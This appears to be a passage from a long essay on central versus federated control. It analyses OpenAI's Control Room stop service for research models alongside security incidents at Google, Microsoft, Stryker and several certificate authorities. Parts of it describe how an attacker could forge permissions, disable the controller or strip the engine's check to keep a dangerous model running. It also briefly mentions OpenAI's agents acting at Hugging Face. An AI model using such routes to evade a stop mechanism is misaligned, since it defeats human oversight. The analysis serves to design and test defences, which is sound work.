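| Three of five must renew permission, fails closed | 0.86% | 14% |

For a single controller, failing closed moves 18 percentage points of risk from the first column to the second. Someone who disables Control Room can interrupt OpenAI's research but cannot keep a dangerous model running by doing so. This is a good trade if a runaway model is much worse than an interrupted experiment.

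The remaining 10% in the first column comes from an attacker who controls the service and can make it return "permitted". Failing closed offers no protection here because nothing appears to have failed. The engine queries the service, receives a valid response and produces the output. The promise to refuse requests after tampering helps only if the engine can detect it. An intruder who removes the mark from a single job is harder to notice than one who shuts the service down, because everything else may keep working normally.

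A quorum reduces this risk, as the last row shows, because an attacker needs to capture three controllers to forge a renewal. The 14% in the second column assumes that the five controllers become unreachable independently, but a single network fault could cut off all of them. If such faults accounted for the whole 20%, the chance of halting a harmless job would be at least 20%.

Five people could not vote on every request to a model, and even five automated services would add delay and more parts that can fail. OpenAI could instead keep one fast service for ordinary decisions and reserve the quorum for rare ones. Any authorised person, or the monitoring system alone, could stop a job. Changing Control Room would take three approvals out of five, and so would restarting a job, since a halted experiment can wait an hour for signatures.

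Even then, an attacker who can change the engine's software can remove the check, however many approvals Control Room requires. A 2% chance of that would raise the total risk to about 2.8%, just as a flaw shared by all five controllers would. The engine's software and the process for updating it therefore need at least as much protection as the service that keeps the list of stopped jobs.

### What OpenAI has not published

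Several facts would help outsiders judge how hard Control Room is to capture. OpenAI has not published:

- who can change Control Room or the check in the engine, and how many people must approve a change;
- who can clear a stop mark and let a job continue;
- how the engines distinguish a genuine answer from one that an intruder has altered;
- whether there is an emergency bypass, and who can use it;
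- how many jobs the service has stopped, and how many of those stops were mistakes;
- whether anyone outside the company has tried to defeat it.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because attackers could use a list of named administrators to choose targets. But a company can say that restarting a stopped job requires more than one employee's approval without revealing which employees can give it.

The question about a bypass usually gets too little attention. Any service that fails closed creates pressure for one, because people whose work has stopped will want to continue while engineers repair the service. A bypass that one administrator can use alone brings back the single point of compromise, and an attacker might cause an outage to get someone to open it.

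On 2 November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would work with its own teams, using its models, to look for weaknesses in its overall security. An obvious test to include would be trying to restart a stopped job without permission.

### Research models only

Control Room covers OpenAI's research, not ChatGPT or the API that other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models. OpenAI says Control Room connects every research inference workload, but 凤凰网 reports that all frontier-model research is connected and other research will follow. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised architecture that already has ways to withdraw a model and handle emergencies.

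It makes sense to begin with research because models in development may not have finished their safety training, and researchers deliberately test dangerous abilities in them. Interruptions are also less disruptive in research. Training programs normally save their progress at intervals, so a halt wastes computing time and delays results but seldom destroys months of work.

Such a failure does much more harm in public services, and OpenAI has had one. In December 2024, it began installing new software to monitor its Kubernetes clusters, the groups of machines that run its models, at 3:12 pm Pacific time. Its products started to degrade four minutes later because the installation had disrupted the clusters' control planes, which the machines serving customers depended on. OpenAI fully restored ChatGPT at 7:01 pm and the API at 7:38 pm. No attacker was involved, and OpenAI had made the change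 as part of an effort to improve reliability.

An outage of Control Room could also weaken OpenAI's security. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon. If those models run as research jobs under Control Room, an outage would stop them along with the models they monitor, and people would have to investigate without them. Any ordinary programs an intruder had already started would keep running. OpenAI would need to run some defensive models outside the service, with a separate way to stop them.

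### Google's opposite choice

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud had the kind of worldwide failure that a central check makes possible. Google Cloud rents out computing power and software services, and its Service Control system checks customers' requests against rules such as quotas, which limit how much each customer may use. As with Control Room, a request must pass this check before the service does the work.

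Willison (2025) quotes Google's explanation of the cause. On 29 May, Google added a quota check and rolled out the code region by region, which normally exposes a fault before it spreads. But the faulty part of the code ran only after a particular kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. The code also lacked proper error handling and a switch to turn the feature off. At about 10:45 am Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change that triggered the fault entered the databases that Service Control reads.

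Google copies quota information around the world, so the bad data soon reached every region. Each region had its own copy of Service Control, and all the copies crashed in the same way when they tried to process the data, according to ByteByteGo's *How the Google Cloud Outage Crashed the Internet*. The regional copies would have protected Google against a broken machine or a fire in one data centre, but not against a common-cause failure such as an error in shared data.

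The outage began at 10:49 am, according to Google's first short report, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025). Engineers had restored every region but one, in the central United States, by 12:48 pm and ended the incident at 1:49 pm. Cyber Security News counted more than 60 affected Google products, including Gmail and Google Drive. The outage also affected other companies that rely on Google, such as Spotify and Cloudflare, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*.

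BTW Media points out that the primary failure did not directly affect rented machines and data streams that were already running. Customers had trouble when they needed something new from the control plane, such as another machine or a change of settings. Control Room, by contrast, checks running jobs repeatedly, so an existing job loses its model within seconds of a failure. That is desirable in a stop mechanism, though a cloud customer would find it intolerable.

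Google also lost the use of its public status page, which depended on the systems that had failed, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers had placed their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too. A service like Control Room would have the same flaw if the engineers' repair tools depended on permissions from the service itself.

In the report, which the software company Ventrata reproduced for its customers, Google promised to divide Service Control into separate modules that fail open, so that if one check breaks, the service skips it and keeps handling requests. Google also promised to audit all its systems that use globally copied data.

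OpenAI and Google made opposite choices because an unchecked request has different consequences for each. If Google's quota check is unavailable for three hours, some customers may exceed their allowance, and Google can bill them later or absorb the loss. Refusing the requests would interrupt email and business software for people around the world. At OpenAI, refusing a request leaves research chips idle, but an unchecked request may come from a model that is breaking into another company.

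The companies also differ in who is affected by a false stop. A Control Room outage mainly affects OpenAI's own researchers, and the company can decide that the protection is worth the disruption. A Service Control outage affects Google's customers, who had no say in how the system would fail.

Whether the system should fail closed when the controller is down depends on the stakes. Suppose failing closed during an outage would cost $10 million in lost research, and a model that nobody can stop would do $1 billion of damage. Failing closed is then worthwhile if the chance of needing a stop during an outage is above 1%. If the worst result of an unchecked request is $1 million in unpaid use, failing closed costs more than it saves, even if the abuse is certain.

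A 1% chance might seem high for accidents, because an outage and a dangerous model would have to coincide, but an attacker can make them coincide. If disabling the controller removes the only way to stop a model, an attacker would do it when the model most needs stopping. This is a strong argument for OpenAI's choice, but a much weaker one for quotas, where the attacker would gain only some free computing.

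It would apply to Google if the company let every kind of check fail open. ThousandEyes found that the June failure also hindered Google's system for deciding what each authenticated user may do. Skipping a quota check for an afternoon is a modest risk, but skipping a permission check could let a stranger read private files. Separate modules allow a broken quota check to let requests through while a broken permission check still blocks them.

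## Microsoft's stolen signing key and the attack on Stryker

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge access tokens and read the email of senior US officials. In March 2026, attackers broke into Stryker, an American company that supplies hospitals with surgical equipment and orthopaedic devices. They reportedly used Stryker's own device-management service to erase thousands of its machines.

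In both cases, attackers used a central administrative system against the people who relied on it. Storm-0558 forged credentials with Microsoft's stolen signing key, while Stryker's attackers apparently issued commands through a real administrator account. A defence against forgery may not stop an attacker who uses a genuine account.

### What a signing key does

When someone signs in to an online service, an identity provider checks who they are and issues a token, which their browser shows to the mail server or any other service. The identity provider signs each token with a private key, and the service checks the signature with a matching public key. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) explains that services trust any request whose signature passes this check, so anyone who obtains the private key can make tokens that work.

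In OpenAI's Control Room, the engine needs the controller's permission to run a job, whereas a mail server can check a token's signature without contacting the identity provider. If the provider is unreachable, new sign-ins fail, but people who already hold tokens can keep working until those expire. However, the provider can't reject a forged token, because the mail server never sends it there to be checked.

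Microsoft used one key to sign tokens for all its consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for companies and government departments, whose accounts belong to a separate system, now called Entra ID, with its own keys. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how that separation failed. In September 2018, the company began publishing the public keys for both systems in one place to help applications that served both kinds of customer. Its software libraries checked that a signature was valid, but not that the key was the right one for the account. When the mail system switched to the shared list in 2022, its developers assumed that the libraries checked both, so from then on a token signed with the consumer key could open a government mailbox.

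The key was also overdue for retirement. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. According to the US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the company replaced its consumer keys infrequently and by hand, then stopped altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. It had automated replacement for enterprise keys but not for consumer keys, and it had no alert to warn staff that an old key was still active.

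The decision is understandable, because a mistake in replacing a key can cause a false stop that locks out legitimate users everywhere, whereas an old key causes no visible trouble until somebody steals it. If Microsoft had replaced the key every month, a thief would have had a few weeks to use it, but the key still worked after seven years.

### Who was affected and who noticed

Storm-0558, which investigators link to the Chinese government, got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts worldwide, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

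The group could have taken far more. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the key, combined with the checking error, gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. Some other applications that relied on Microsoft's identity system would also have accepted the forged tokens. Microsoft believes the group chose its targets narrowly because a wider search was more likely to be detected. As at Hugging Face, the intruders' narrow aims seem to have limited the damage.

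The State Department was the first to notice the breach, on 15 June. Its security team had written an alarm, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that searched a log of mailbox access for unusual activity. The alarm had gone off falsely before, and the new activity could have been innocent, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the next day. Only customers with a premium licence could see that log, and few if any of the other victims had one. The Commerce Department learned of its own breach from Microsoft on 23 June. Microsoft then switched on the fuller logging, but had no records of earlier activity to supply because it had never collected them.

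Microsoft's investigators first assumed that the intruders had stolen genuine tokens, probably from infected devices. Acting on Microsoft's early advice, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices, which did not help the investigation. On 26 June, Microsoft realised that the tokens had not come from its identity system.

Microsoft acted quickly once it knew what to stop. By its own account, it blocked the forged tokens in enterprise mail on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June and blocked the remaining consumer tokens on 3 July. The Board says that Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, but also that the intruders' use of the key was discovered on 26 June, so Microsoft's sequence is easier to believe. Besides revoking the key, Microsoft had to clear credentials derived from it from various caches. Such caches can delay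 a stop, as Control Room's does.

Microsoft, the central owner, noticed nothing for at least a month, spent ten days working out what had happened, and then took about a day to cut off enterprise access. Storm-0558 began phishing its former victims almost immediately afterwards, a good sign that the forged tokens no longer worked.

### The Review Board's findings

The Cyber Safety Review Board was a panel of government officials and private experts that examined major security incidents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures in Government Email* (2024), the Board's report, which the Department of Homeland Security published on 2 April 2024, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and should never have occurred. The Board blamed a series of avoidable errors and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also noted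 that other large cloud companies already had controls that Microsoft lacked.

Nobody has established how or when Storm-0558 got the key. In September 2023, Microsoft posted a likely explanation that relied on a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed program's memory, although it had not found one containing the key. According to the post, a signing system crashed in April 2021, the resulting dump contained the key, and staff moved it to a less protected network, where the intruders could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted to the Board in November 2023 that the post was inaccurate, and corrected it publicly on 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

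Microsoft's teams worked through 46 hypotheses about how Storm-0558 got the key, including a malicious insider and a quantum computer able to break the encryption. Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, entering through the laptop of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft had bought the year before. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this break-in led to the theft or that the key leaked through operational errors, but it thinks the first is probable and, in its March 2024 correction, still treats the second as the leading hypothesis.

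This gap matters more than the inquiry's other unanswered questions. Microsoft has since replaced the keys, moved them to the better-protected store it uses for enterprise keys and isolated the systems that issue them. These sensible repairs would block many possible routes. But without knowing which route the intruders took, Microsoft cannot prove that it has closed it, and the Board could not rule out that the intruders had taken other keys.

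The Board's technical advice draws on what Microsoft's competitors were already doing. Google records many of the credentials it issues in a database, so its services can reject one that isn't there. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys, so a stolen key affects only that customer. At Amazon, each signature authorises only one specific action. However, checking credentials against a database depends on being able to reach it. During an outage, services must either accept credentials they can't check (failing open) or reject them (failing closed), a choice they don't face when they check only a signature.

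The Board also faulted Microsoft for using many different libraries to check tokens, and recommended a common one. Castro and Liskov wanted every machine in a group to run different software, but their machines vote, so a flaw in one program gives an attacker only one vote. Each of Microsoft's services decided alone, so a flaw in one gave the attacker everything behind that service. Variety makes a system safer if an attacker has to beat several checks, but less safe if beating any one of them is enough. A common library can still have a flaw that affects every service, but its owner can fix it once for all of them.

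### The Entra ID flaw of 2025

Two years later, a researcher found a way to gain similar access without stealing a key. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) describes a flaw in Entra ID, CVE-2025-55241, that would have let an attacker impersonate any user in almost any organisation, including its most powerful administrators. The attacker could have read staff details, security settings and device recovery keys without leaving a trace in the victim's logs. Changes would usually have been logged, but they would have looked like the work of a legitimate administrator. Separate government clouds were probably out of reach because they use their own signing keys. Mollema reported the flaw on 14 July 2025, and Microsoft fixed it worldwide on 17 July and added further restrictions on 6 August. Mollema published the details on 17 September. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025),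 gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

Microsoft found no sign in its monitoring data that anyone had exploited the flaw. This is reassuring, but full logs would have provided stronger evidence. Practical 365's *Death by Token* points out that the flaw remained despite the Secure Future Initiative, the company-wide security programme Microsoft announced in November 2023. Someone outside Microsoft found the flaw while preparing a conference talk.

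### The attack on Stryker

Companies use device-management services such as Microsoft's Intune to install software on thousands of laptops and phones, enforce security settings and erase lost devices. Such a service is a control plane, and its wipe command is a drastic form of stop order. Anyone who controls an account with the right permissions can halt the company's machines and erase their data.

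Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) confirm that a cyberattack on 11 March 2026 disrupted the company's internal Microsoft systems around the world and interrupted its ordering, manufacturing and shipping. They also describe a malicious file that let the intruder run commands and hide its activity but could not spread. Stryker, which had at first reported no sign of malware, found the file with help from Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. An attacker with access to a device-management service hardly needs malware, because erasing machines is one of the service's ordinary functions.

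In an alert on 18 March, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) linked the Stryker attack to the targeting of device-management systems and urged organisations to secure Intune. Microsoft and Stryker both contributed to the alert. CISA comes close to confirming the method but does not state outright that the attackers used Intune to wipe Stryker's machines. That account comes from news reports.

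The number of machines is even less certain. Cybersecurity Dive reports thousands, while Fixed Intel (2026) gives nearly 80,000, repeating a story by the security news site BleepingComputer. McCann (2026), in *Stryker Cyberattackers Used Microsoft Intune to Wipe Thousands of Devices*, reports that Handala, an Iran-backed group that took responsibility, claimed to have hit more than 200,000 systems and closed offices in 79 countries. Stryker has not confirmed any of these figures in its updates. "Thousands" is the safest figure, since Handala had every reason to exaggerate.

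BleepingComputer also reported, citing an unnamed source, that the attackers compromised one administrator's account and used it to create another with the role of Global Administrator, which carries the widest rights in an organisation's Microsoft systems. If that is right, one compromised account was enough to order a false stop across the company.

Stryker kept its medical products separate from its office systems, which prevented much worse harm. Its hospital beds and defibrillators did not depend on the affected network. Its devices for counting surgical sponges and measuring blood loss could run for up to 30 days without a connection, and several hospital services ran on Amazon's or Google's cloud. Even so, people who cannot tell how far an attack has spread may stop using systems that still work. Some hospitals and software suppliers may have temporarily stopped sending data through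 LIFENET, which carries readings from Stryker's defibrillators, though it was working normally.

Stryker acknowledged that shipping delays had forced hospitals to reschedule some operations that needed personalised implants. A missing implant can delay an operation even when the surgical robot is safe to use. *Agency Asks Companies to Secure Microsoft Tool After Stryker Cyberattack* (Rebolledo, 2026) also cites a report of delayed surgery, alongside Stryker's statement that the attack had affected no patient-related services.

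On 9 April, 29 days after the attack, Stryker told the US financial regulator that its factories were fully operational and its ordering systems restored (MassDevice, 2026). The company judged the effect on its first-quarter results to be material. Those results fell short of analysts' forecasts, but Stryker kept its own forecast for the year.

A job halted under Control Room can restart as soon as somebody approves it, but a wiped laptop has to be rebuilt, so a company should want different behavior from the two systems when the controller is unreachable. A laptop that can't contact its management service normally fails open, meaning it keeps working with its last settings. This helps during a malicious wipe, because a laptop that is switched off or disconnected can't receive the order until it comes back online.

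### Approval by a second administrator

CISA's most relevant recommendation is to turn on an Intune feature called Multi Admin Approval. With the right policy in place, a wipe requested by one administrator doesn't run until a second administrative account approves it. The same rule can cover other powerful changes, such as new scripts, applications and administrative roles. Intune is still a central system with one owner, but this feature can require a quorum of two for its most dangerous commands.

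In the earlier table, a company with five administrators has a 41% chance of a forged order if any one of them can wipe machines alone, and an 8.1% chance if two must agree. The improvement depends on the accounts being independent, and the reported Stryker attack shows how they might not be. An intruder who can create administrators may be able to create the second approver. The approval rule therefore has to cover appointing administrators as well as wiping machines, which means protecting Entra ID, where the most powerful roles are assigned, as well as Intune.

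A real second person can also make a mistake, and attackers have gotten signers to approve disastrous transactions by deceiving them about what they were signing. But anyone who read a request to erase 80,000 machines before dawn would at least find it odd.

Approval takes time, and if a thief steals a director's laptop on a Saturday night, the company won't want to wait until Monday for a second administrator. It could let any one administrator lock a device, which is easy to undo, and require two to erase it. With Control Room, it made sense to require a quorum only for restarts. A wipe does lasting harm, so here the stop itself should require a quorum.

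CISA also advises companies to limit which devices each administrator can control. If twenty administrators each manage a twentieth of the machines, a single captured account can wipe only 5% of them. This is a modest form of federated control within one company, and the company loses its protection if any account can still control all the machines.

### Forged authority and misused authority

Storm-0558's tokens were forgeries, since Microsoft's identity system had never issued them. At Stryker, if the reports are correct, the commands were genuine in every technical sense, and the only thing wrong was who had given them. The main defences divide accordingly:

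| Defence | Against forged tokens | Against a captured administrator account |
|---|---|---|
| Check each token against a record of those issued | Exposes the forgery | No help, because the system did issue the token |
| Replace signing keys often | Shortens the life of a stolen key | No help |
| Use a separate key for each customer | Confines a theft to one customer | No help |
| Require sign-in that resists phishing | No help, because a forger never signs in | Makes the account harder to capture |
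| Limit each administrator's rights | Little help if the forger can impersonate anyone | Limits the damage from one account |
| Require a second administrator | Little help if the forger can impersonate both | Stops an attacker who holds only one account |
| Watch for unusual activity | Exposed Storm-0558 at the State Department | May catch a mass wipe, if someone can react in time |

The row on second administrators shows a limit of any quorum inside a central system. Intune counts approvals from two accounts but relies on Entra ID to establish whose accounts they are. An attacker who can forge identities for the whole organisation might therefore supply both approvals. Two approvers give full protection only if one stolen key cannot forge both identities, for example because each approver uses a separate key held on separate hardware.

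OpenAI's agents used both methods at Hugging Face. A company that prepares for only one kind of attack leaves the other open.

### The advantage of a single owner

Central control also made the repairs much faster. When Microsoft revoked the stolen key, it cut off Storm-0558 from every customer, including those that would never have found the intrusion alone. After that, only the intruders had any reason to use the key, so Microsoft could identify the victims by searching its records for that signature. In 2025 it repaired the Entra ID flaw worldwide three days after Mollema's report. If each organisation had run its own copy of the software, many would probably have taken months to install the fix, and attackers could have studied the fix in the meantime.

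If each organisation had run its own identity system with its own keys, a single theft could not have opened mailboxes at 22 of them. But many would have run those systems badly and suffered separate break-ins. Central control replaces many small failures with a few very large ones, which the owner can repair quickly if somebody notices them.

Microsoft's customers were worst off when it came to noticing the attack, because they depended on the company to detect it, explain it correctly and tell them about it. Some recipients took Microsoft's warnings for spam. Congressman Bacon thought the email telling him to change his password looked fraudulent, and he learned what had happened from the FBI. The fix for the Entra ID flaw required no action from customers, and SecurityWeek argues that Microsoft's brief notice saying so disguised how serious the flaw had been. A central owner that can repair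 a failure without its customers' help can also leave them unaware of how much they had at stake, which is why the Board wanted cloud companies to disclose even flaws that customers don't need to act on.

The remedy for the Stryker attack, requiring a second administrator's approval, spread more slowly because Microsoft and CISA could only recommend it and each organisation had to turn it on. Microsoft could make it the default, which would protect customers who never read the alert, but a small firm with only one administrator could not then wipe a stolen laptop until it appointed another.

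## Web certificates: many authorities, each able to vouch for any site

Unlike Microsoft's customers, who depended on one company's signing keys, web browsers depend on the keys of many organisations, almost any of which can vouch for any site. When a browser connects to a bank, the bank's server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties the site's name to its public key. A certificate authority, usually a company, signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. Each browser has a list of authorities it trusts, called a root store, and accepts a certificate if a chain of signatures leads back to one of them. Authorities normally use their root keys only rarely, and sign everyday certificates with intermediate keys that they have certified with a root key.

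Control of web certificates is federated. Each authority decides for itself which sites to vouch for, and browsers accept all of their decisions. Unlike the domain name system, web certificates have no single key at their root.

A bank that chooses the most careful authority therefore gains no protection from the others, because a forger needs only one authority that the victim's browser trusts. In the earlier table, an attacker who could use any one of five controllers, each with a 10% chance of capture, had a 41% chance of success. Making each authority safer helps little if there are many more of them. With 50 authorities that each have a 1% chance of capture, the attacker's chance is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. The network company Cloudflare, which had certificates issued for its service without permission, makes the same complaint in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates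 for 1.1.1.1* (2025), writing that one rogue authority is enough to put everyone at risk.

### DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. The fullest account is *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), which the Dutch government commissioned from the security company Fox-IT. It traces the first break-in to 17 June. On 1 July the intruder reached the network that held the signing systems, and on 10 July issued the first false certificate. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that there might be more.

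Under DigiNotar's two-person rule, a second employee had to approve each certificate request. Staff also had to use a smartcard and a PIN to activate the signing keys, which were kept in special hardware in a guarded room. But once a key was active, the software signed requests automatically, so an intruder who controlled the server could sign certificates without anyone's approval.

Another reason some keys had to be active was that DigiNotar's servers used them to automatically sign lists of cancelled certificates. Keeping these keys active gave the intruder an opportunity to make bad certificates.

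The intruder compromised all eight servers that managed DigiNotar's certificate authorities. Those servers also stored their own logs, which the intruder altered, so logs without suspicious entries were not evidence that nothing had happened. DigiNotar could no longer establish which certificates it had signed.

Its staff discovered the false certificates on 19 July, when they repaired a routine test that checked issued certificates against the office records. They revoked these, found more over the next eight days, and hired an outside firm. By the end of the month they believed the intrusion was over, but they had missed a certificate valid for Google's sites.

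In August, attackers used that certificate to place themselves between Google and people in Iran, probably reading their traffic and collecting passwords. Fox-IT counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count only roughly indicates how many people were affected, because a household or office can share an address and one person can use several.

The false certificates became public on 28 August, 49 days after the first was issued, when a Gmail user posted a browser warning on a Google help forum. The user was running Chrome, which made an extra check on certificates for Google's own sites. A browser that made only the standard checks would have accepted the certificate.

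DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in the company and put its own director in charge of operations, and most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar dropped it. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

Federation makes an authority replaceable only for customers who have prepared to replace it. An ordinary website could replace its DigiNotar certificate with one from a competitor. The Dutch state had more trouble because it used DigiNotar's certificates for services such as citizen login and vehicle registration. DigiNotar did not revoke the last of its government-accredited certificates until 28 September. The tax administration kept some of its certificates even longer, after adding safeguards and accepting the remaining risk. Investigators could not shut down two computers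 for examination because they were too important to tax and customs.

### Revocation as a stop order

A certificate is like a permission to run an AI system until a set date, and revoking the certificate is like ordering the system to stop early. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) explains that an authority may need to revoke a certificate because someone has stolen the site's private key or because the authority issued the certificate by mistake. The authority can publish a signed list of revoked certificates or run a service that tells browsers whether a particular certificate is still good.

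A revocation order can't help unless somebody knows to give it. Fox-IT counted victims using records from DigiNotar's own checking service, where hundreds of thousands of browsers had checked the Google certificate. DigiNotar had not revoked it, so the check did not protect them. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar began treating every certificate missing from its records as revoked rather than valid. This might still have missed some false certificates, because the intruder may have been able to give them the serial numbers of genuine ones.

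An order to revoke a certificate also has to reach the browser. Browsers that could not reach the checking service usually loaded the site anyway, so the check failed open. Browser makers chose this because, if the check had failed closed, an outage at one authority would have blocked every site that used it, and people could not have opened the login page of a hotel's wireless network before they were online.

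But anyone who can exploit a false certificate can already intercept traffic between the victim and the site, so they can usually block the query too. The check therefore worked badly against the attackers it was meant to stop, although it worked well against honest mistakes.

Google and Mozilla now send lists of blocked certificates and keys to their browsers in the background. The browser checks a copy on the user's machine, so an attacker has to block the update rather than a single query. This makes revocation much more dependable, but it also moves the power to order it from the certificate authority to the browser maker.

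### Public logs

DigiNotar's failure led to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs run by several independent organisations. An authority submits each certificate to the logs and receives signed timestamps. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, but the logs do not approve certificates.

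A forger who wants to stay hidden must therefore obtain false timestamps as well as a certificate. Suppose there are five authorities and five logs under separate operators, each with an independent 10% chance of capture. The chance of capturing at least one authority and at least two logs is 0.41 × 0.081, or about 3.3%. The chance of forging a certificate openly is still 41%, and the forged certificate works until someone notices it.

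Wrongly issued certificates can go unreported for a long time. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a Cloudflare service that millions of devices use to look up website names. Fina said they were internal tests in which someone had entered the wrong address. The certificates were in the public logs, but nobody reported them publicly until 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first was issued. Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, found three still valid two days later.

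Cloudflare helps run the logs and alerts its customers to unexpected certificates, but it missed these. Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, and it had not turned them on for all its own domains because they produced too many unhelpful warnings. Its staff also misjudged the first two reports. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates, and Chrome, Firefox and Apple's products did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft's did. The discovery was lucky, because most software that looks up website names does not require certificates to appear in a log.

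The logs worked better in 2026, after hijackers took over domains under the national suffixes of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports that a search of the logs turned up 32 unauthorized certificates. Google blocked the certificates it knew about and used the logs to find other victims, according to its *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026).

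This attack didn't require capturing an authority, because authorities check that an applicant controls the domain, and the hijackers did. All the authorities rely on the domain name system for that check, so a failure there can mislead any of them, however well they protect their keys. Google advises domain owners to publish a record naming the authorities they use. Authorities must respect this record, but a captured one can ignore it, and a hijacker who controls the domain may be able to change it.

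### Shorter lifetimes

Browser makers and authorities have also reduced their reliance on stop orders by making permissions expire sooner. The CA/Browser Forum (2025), through which they set common rules, published a plan in April 2025 to cut the maximum lifetime of a web certificate from 398 days to 47, in stages that Helme lists in *shorter certificates are coming*. New certificates have been limited to 200 days since 15 March 2026.

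| Certificate issued from | Maximum lifetime | Approximate renewals a year | Average time left if a thief steals the site's key on a random day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 1 | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 2 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 4 | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 8 | 24 days |

The last two columns apply only if a site keeps each certificate for its full term. Many sites already renew more often, since Let's Encrypt, one of the largest authorities, was issuing 90-day certificates well before the new limits. The forum is also cutting how long an authority may rely on an old check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10.

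Expiry works even when an attacker blocks every message, because the browser needs only the certificate and a correct clock. The cached permissions in OpenAI's Control Room expire in the same way. If an authority is unreachable, its existing certificates keep working until they expire, and then the sites fail closed. A site that renews a 47-day certificate two weeks early can survive a two-week outage, but one that waits until the last day may go down as soon as the authority does.

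Short lifetimes would have done less against DigiNotar's intruder. A 47-day certificate issued on 10 July 2011 would have expired on 26 August, two days before the forum post and after most of a month of spying. Short lifetimes help when a website's key is stolen, but an intruder who still controls an authority can issue a new certificate each time the old one expires.

### eMudhra's weak keys

In October 2026 an outside researcher showed that anyone could have obtained such a key. On 30 April 2025 the Indian authority eMudhra had created eight intermediate keys that were short enough to guess. One was the number 4, whereas a proper key is a random number of about 116 digits. Anyone who worked out the keys could have impersonated any website, as Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) acknowledges.

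The weakness lasted 535 days before the researcher reported it to Google on 17 October 2026. According to Generator Labs' *The eMudhra CA Keys Anyone Could Calculate* (2026), Google took 100 minutes to block the six keys that could sign web certificates, Mozilla finished its own block within three hours of hearing about the problem, and eMudhra revoked the certificates for all eight keys the next morning.

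An early warning had come in June 2025, when Sectigo, a larger authority that had also vouched for the eight keys, told eMudhra that signatures on its revocation lists were failing. The lists had been signed with different keys from the certificates. eMudhra treated this as a configuration error and re-signed the lists with the weak keys, which fixed the mismatch but left the danger from those keys unresolved.

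*How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* (Hanno, 2026) describes a second near miss. Hanno develops a tool that searches for unsafe keys, and in November 2025 someone proposed adding a check for very small ones. Hanno had already generated a sample that included one of eMudhra's keys, but put off the check to look for a more elegant method. Hanno considers such a complete compromise of authorities' keys unprecedented. The DigiNotar case is consistent with this, because the intruder used keys inside protected hardware and may not have been able to copy them.

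| Authority | First false certificate or weak key | Outsiders raised the alarm | Delay | Browser or system makers' response after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 10 July 2011 | 28 August 2011 | 49 days | Most had withdrawn trust after about a week |
| Fina | 18 February 2024 | 1 September 2025 | 561 days | Microsoft began blocking in under three days |
| eMudhra | 30 April 2025 | 17 October 2026 | 535 days | Chrome blocked the keys in 100 minutes |

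Blocking became faster after DigiNotar, but detection did not. This comparison is a little unfair to the newer defences, because DigiNotar's attackers exposed themselves by using a false certificate against a huge number of people, while nobody has found victims in the other two cases. Google found no logged certificate that depended on eMudhra's six weak web keys, but a forger could still have used one of those keys without leaving a trace by targeting software that doesn't check the logs.

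The same software did not receive the rapid stop. Common programs that servers use to fetch web pages, such as curl, receive no block lists from a browser maker and often do not check revocation. Generator Labs found that a standard server still accepted a certificate under one of the compromised keys three days after Chrome rejected it. Protecting those machines required each software supplier to publish a fix and each owner to install it.

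### The browser makers' power

Federation did limit the damage from these failures. eMudhra initially estimated that its customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026), but they could get replacements from other authorities. By 22 October eMudhra had decided to close its web certificate business. If it had been the only authority, browser makers would have had to either tolerate forgery or break secure connections across the web.

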